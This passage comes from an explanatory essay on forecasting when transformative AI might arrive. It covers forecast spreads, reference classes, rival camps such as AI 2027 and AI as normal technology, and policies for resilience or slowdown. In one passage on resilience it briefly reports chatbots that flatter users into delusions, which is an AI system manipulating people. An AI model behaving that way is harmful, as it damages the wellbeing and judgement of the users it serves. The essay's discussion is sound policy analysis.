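The last column shows the forecast of someone who widens the range only toward later arrival. The chance of arrival within three years stays at 1%, and the chance of a wait of more than 30 years rises to 14%.

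| | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1.0 | Room added only for late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| 3 to 10 years | 49% | 39% | 27% |
| 10 to 30 years | 49% | 36% | 58% |
| After 30 years | 1% | 14% | 14% |
| Median | 10 years | 10 years | 15 years |

Doubling the forecast's spread makes both very early and very late arrival at least ten times as likely without moving the median. Widening it only toward late arrival moves the median almost five years later, and uncertainty alone doesn't justify that shift.

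The example also shows why uncertainty doesn't justify carrying on as if nothing much will change. Planning only for a world without transformative AI is a bet that it is more than a few decades away, which has only a 14% chance even under the wider forecast. Ord describes two related mistakes among policymakers. One is to pick whichever date in the credible range is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, when it probably won't until events are under way and only crude responses remain.

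### What to compare AI with

Taking the outside view requires a set of similar cases, and people disagree about what AI is similar to.

| Comparison | What it suggests | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Large effects after decades of reorganisation | Electricity did not help to invent better electricity |
| Past AI booms | Disappointment and a fall in funding | Earlier booms produced nothing like today's revenue or results |
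| The arrival of humans | A more capable kind of mind can remake the world | There is only one case, and it took many thousands of years |

A forecast about AI depends on which past events it is compared to, and forecasters can't determine from data how much weight each comparison deserves. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Suppose the comparison with electricity implies a 5% chance that AI transforms society within ten years, past booms imply 1%, and the arrival of humans implies 50%. Equal weights give 19%. Putting 80% of the weight on electricity and splitting the rest equally gives 9%, while putting 80% on the arrival of humans gives 41%.

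In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no useful reference class for the risk of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can price the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but estimates of AI risk are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. The same essay uses the history of electricity to predict AI's economic effects. These positions are more consistent than they seem, because the comparison with electricity mainly requires that firms and workers change their habits slowly, which depends more on people than on the technology. The comparison becomes weaker if AI can reorganise firms' work for them.

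Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) argues that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet. If so, forecasters should give less weight to every comparison, including the alarming ones.

Fisher and Severini argue that people's readings of history influence these choices more than technical knowledge does. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to alter society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) proves feasible. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead, while weak ones are willing to predict but expect slower growth.

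The camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent and whether anyone could tell, how much history a forecaster should use, and whether technology will grow exponentially, steadily or hardly at all. In Fisher and Severini's account, growth accelerates if new ideas outpace bottlenecks, stays steady if the two match, and stalls if bottlenecks outpace ideas.

A long dispute between Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis shows that the same data can support very different forecasts. Modis's research supplied much of the data behind Kurzweil's best-known book. Kurzweil thought the data showed exponential growth that began with the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and would continue, and he expected humans and machines to merge in the mid-2040s. Modis thought the data showed the middle of an S-curve, in which growth eventually levels off. Forecasts based on S-curves are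 no more reliable, though. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected use to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

Fisher and Severini go too far if they mean that evidence can't narrow the dispute. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that AI trained on human behaviour will do no better than people where there is little information about what a good outcome is. AI's results in mathematics have since refuted any broader version of that claim. They don't refute Acemoglu's own version, because a computer can check a proof, so it is clear what a good outcome is. The disagreement is now about how well AI does open-ended work, which researchers can test.

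They also warn that confidence can be self-fulfilling, because companies and states that think human-level AI is inevitable will race to build it first. This is a good reason to avoid overstating how certain a date is, but it doesn't justify lowering the probability, since a belief can be true even if holding it causes harm.

### Decisions that a wide range can settle

A forecast that spans almost a century may seem useless. When Ord wrote, his median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years away, even wider than the example with a spread of 1.0.

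Many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a hospital group can spend $1 million now on preparations that would save it $20 million if AI transforms its work within three years, and nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%. If a narrow forecast and a wide one both have a median of 10 years, but the narrow one gives a 1% chance of transformation within three years and the wide one gives 11%, the group should prepare only if it accepts the wide, less certain forecast.

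Humility also requires taking the later dates in the forecast range seriously. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving before then. The book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. He adds that work on AI safety may do more good now than later because fewer people are doing it now, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

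Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations of this kind when governments use them to justify restrictions. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 10%, a government that would act at 5% still doesn't know whether to act. It is also uncertain whether a policy would help or harm, and by how much, and citizens can reasonably refuse to give up freedoms on the basis of a guess. These objections are serious for drastic measures but less so for cheap preparations, which would be worthwhile under most of the estimates. Declining to estimate doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a government that does nothing is acting as if the chance were below its threshold.

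### Practices, and how well they work

A single date can leave out most of a forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord gives Kokotajlo's forecast from 2026, before November's revision, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord fears that people will call the *AI 2027* scenario a failed prediction if its events don't happen in 2027. Publishing the whole range makes that misreading harder, though the range may still be wrong.

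When forecasts disagree, forecasters should average the probabilities and not just the dates. Suppose one model has a median arrival time of 5 years and another a median of 20, both lognormal with a spread of 0.5. Averaging their probabilities gives an 8% chance of arrival within 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 30. Using a middle date of 10 years with the same spread gives about 1% for each, because it ignores the disagreement between the models.

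Combining forecasts improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament, but it helps much less when the forecasts share an error, as the energy modellers' projections did. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods, including extending trends in the quality of AI's research judgement, the share of Anthropic's research that is automated and how much faster staff say they work. They also kept only those runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up. Requiring the runs to match one more data point, a lower figure for May, made the forecast slower. They could not firmly establish why the original model had been wrong.

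*When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes an "evidence ladder". Forecasters would first publish forecasts of near-term events and have them scored often, then link them into chains so that early results update later forecasts. Long-term commitments would have to pass these tests and include review dates.

The essay's simple model assumes that forecasting skill falls by a constant percentage with each additional year ahead, while the stakes of a decision grow. If stakes grow 3% a year and skill falls 2%, acting on a forecast 100 years ahead is worth 2.7 times as much as acting on one for today. If skill falls 5%, it is worth about a seventh as much. Nobody has measured how fast skill falls for AI forecasts, and the essay suggests estimating the rate from old forecasts, such as those made in 2015 about 2025. The model also assumes that skill is unrelated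 to the stakes, so it will overstate the value of acting on long-range forecasts if the most important outcomes are the hardest to foresee.

Frequent scoring shows who is good at near-term questions, but that skill may not carry over to other kinds of questions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discuss the predictions Kokotajlo made in 2021 about the years to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

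Forecasters can write down in advance which events would change their minds. An event is useful for this if it is much more likely under one view than under a rival view. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the view that AI will soon automate its own research and 70% to the view that it won't. The table shows how two possible events would change the 30%.

| Event | Chance if automation is near | Chance if it isn't | New probability that it is near |
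|---|---|---|---|
| AI sets another benchmark record | 95% | 85% | 32% |
| AI passes a test of open-ended research | 60% | 10% | 72% |

The figures are invented, but there is some basis for giving benchmark records little weight. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in late 2025, people from both camps agreed that AI would probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor also found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had drawn people to their view, which predicts slow effects even if abilities improve quickly.

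The joint statement also shows why people should write such expectations down, and how two camps with opposite views can make the same mistake. All the signatories expected that AI would probably not match top humans at virtually everything before 2029, but a year later the AI 2027 forecasters among them had visibly changed their minds. The signatories also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks doubtful after September's Millennium Prize result, although mathematicians directed the agents.

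*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes tests of open-ended research in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers produced by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly as models improve, partly to give early warning of AI that automates AI research. Their paper was published on 10 November, the same day that Lifland and colleagues forecast such automation for 2027. If agents keep failing these tests through 2027 while forecasters report rapid automation inside companies, at least one of these kinds of evidence must be misleading.

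A plan that works whether AI advances quickly or slowly doesn't depend on accurately predicting when advances will happen. However, Larsen (2026) points out in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, that plans meant to fit many possible futures tend to stay abstract, so their trade-offs and contradictions go unnoticed. Working a plan through in a detailed scenario can expose these. To avoid relying on one vivid story, planners could test the same plan in several scenarios, including some in which little happens for ten years.

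### Resilience and early preparation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage when harm occurs. Their best argument is that people have been poor at guessing which harms will come. They note in their guide that AI companions and chatbots that flatter users into delusions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many expected did not happen. A government that had prepared only for election manipulation would have misdirected its effort. Incident reporting, better software defences, a free press and more technical expertise in government should help even against harms that nobody has predicted.

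They also argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and many products that rely on the same AI model could similarly share a weakness.

The AI Futures Project puts more weight on the possibility that there won't be time to adapt. If AI able to replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, a law that takes three years to pass will come too late. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to make such a system safe. They call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. *AI 2040* describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In an article introducing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues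 (2026) stress that it is a recommendation and not a prediction, and say that in their story superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay would give society "more time to prepare".

This argument doesn't require anyone to be confident of an early date. Preparing too soon would waste money and delay useful products, perhaps including medicines. Preparing too late might cause harm that can't be undone. When one mistake is that much worse than the other, an 11% chance of arrival within three years can justify a great deal of preparation.

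The two approaches have opposite strengths and weaknesses. Resilience takes time to build, and the United States may already be adopting AI too fast for that. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure and that it is being adopted faster than people can guard against the risks. This also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adoption will be slow where mistakes are dangerous.

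A long delay would require governments to watch each other's computing centres for years, which gets harder as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs. The AI Futures Project's plan would spread power among more companies and countries, which partly addresses the complaint about single points of failure.

The two camps disagree about fewer policies than their forecasts suggest. The table draws on the Knight essay and the joint statement.

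| Policy | If AI changes society gradually | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, published safety reports, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Technical expertise in government | Helps | Helps |
| Keeping current AI from controlling critical systems on its own | Helps | Helps |
| Releasing powerful models for anyone to use | Spreads power and strengthens defences | Could release a system that nobody can control |
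| Limiting who can build powerful models | Concentrates power | Leaves fewer developers to watch |

Governments can adopt the first three policies without settling on a date. Ord would also divide effort between preparing for early and late arrival. He thinks the world does too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may neglect projects that need five years or more to produce results.

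Policymakers have to choose between the last two policies. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging open models while being ready to change course. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that their framework might stop working after a sudden break, such as AI that improves itself. Changing course then depends on noticing the break in time, and nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A limit on development is easier to reverse in principle, but companies and agencies that benefit from it may fight to keep it.
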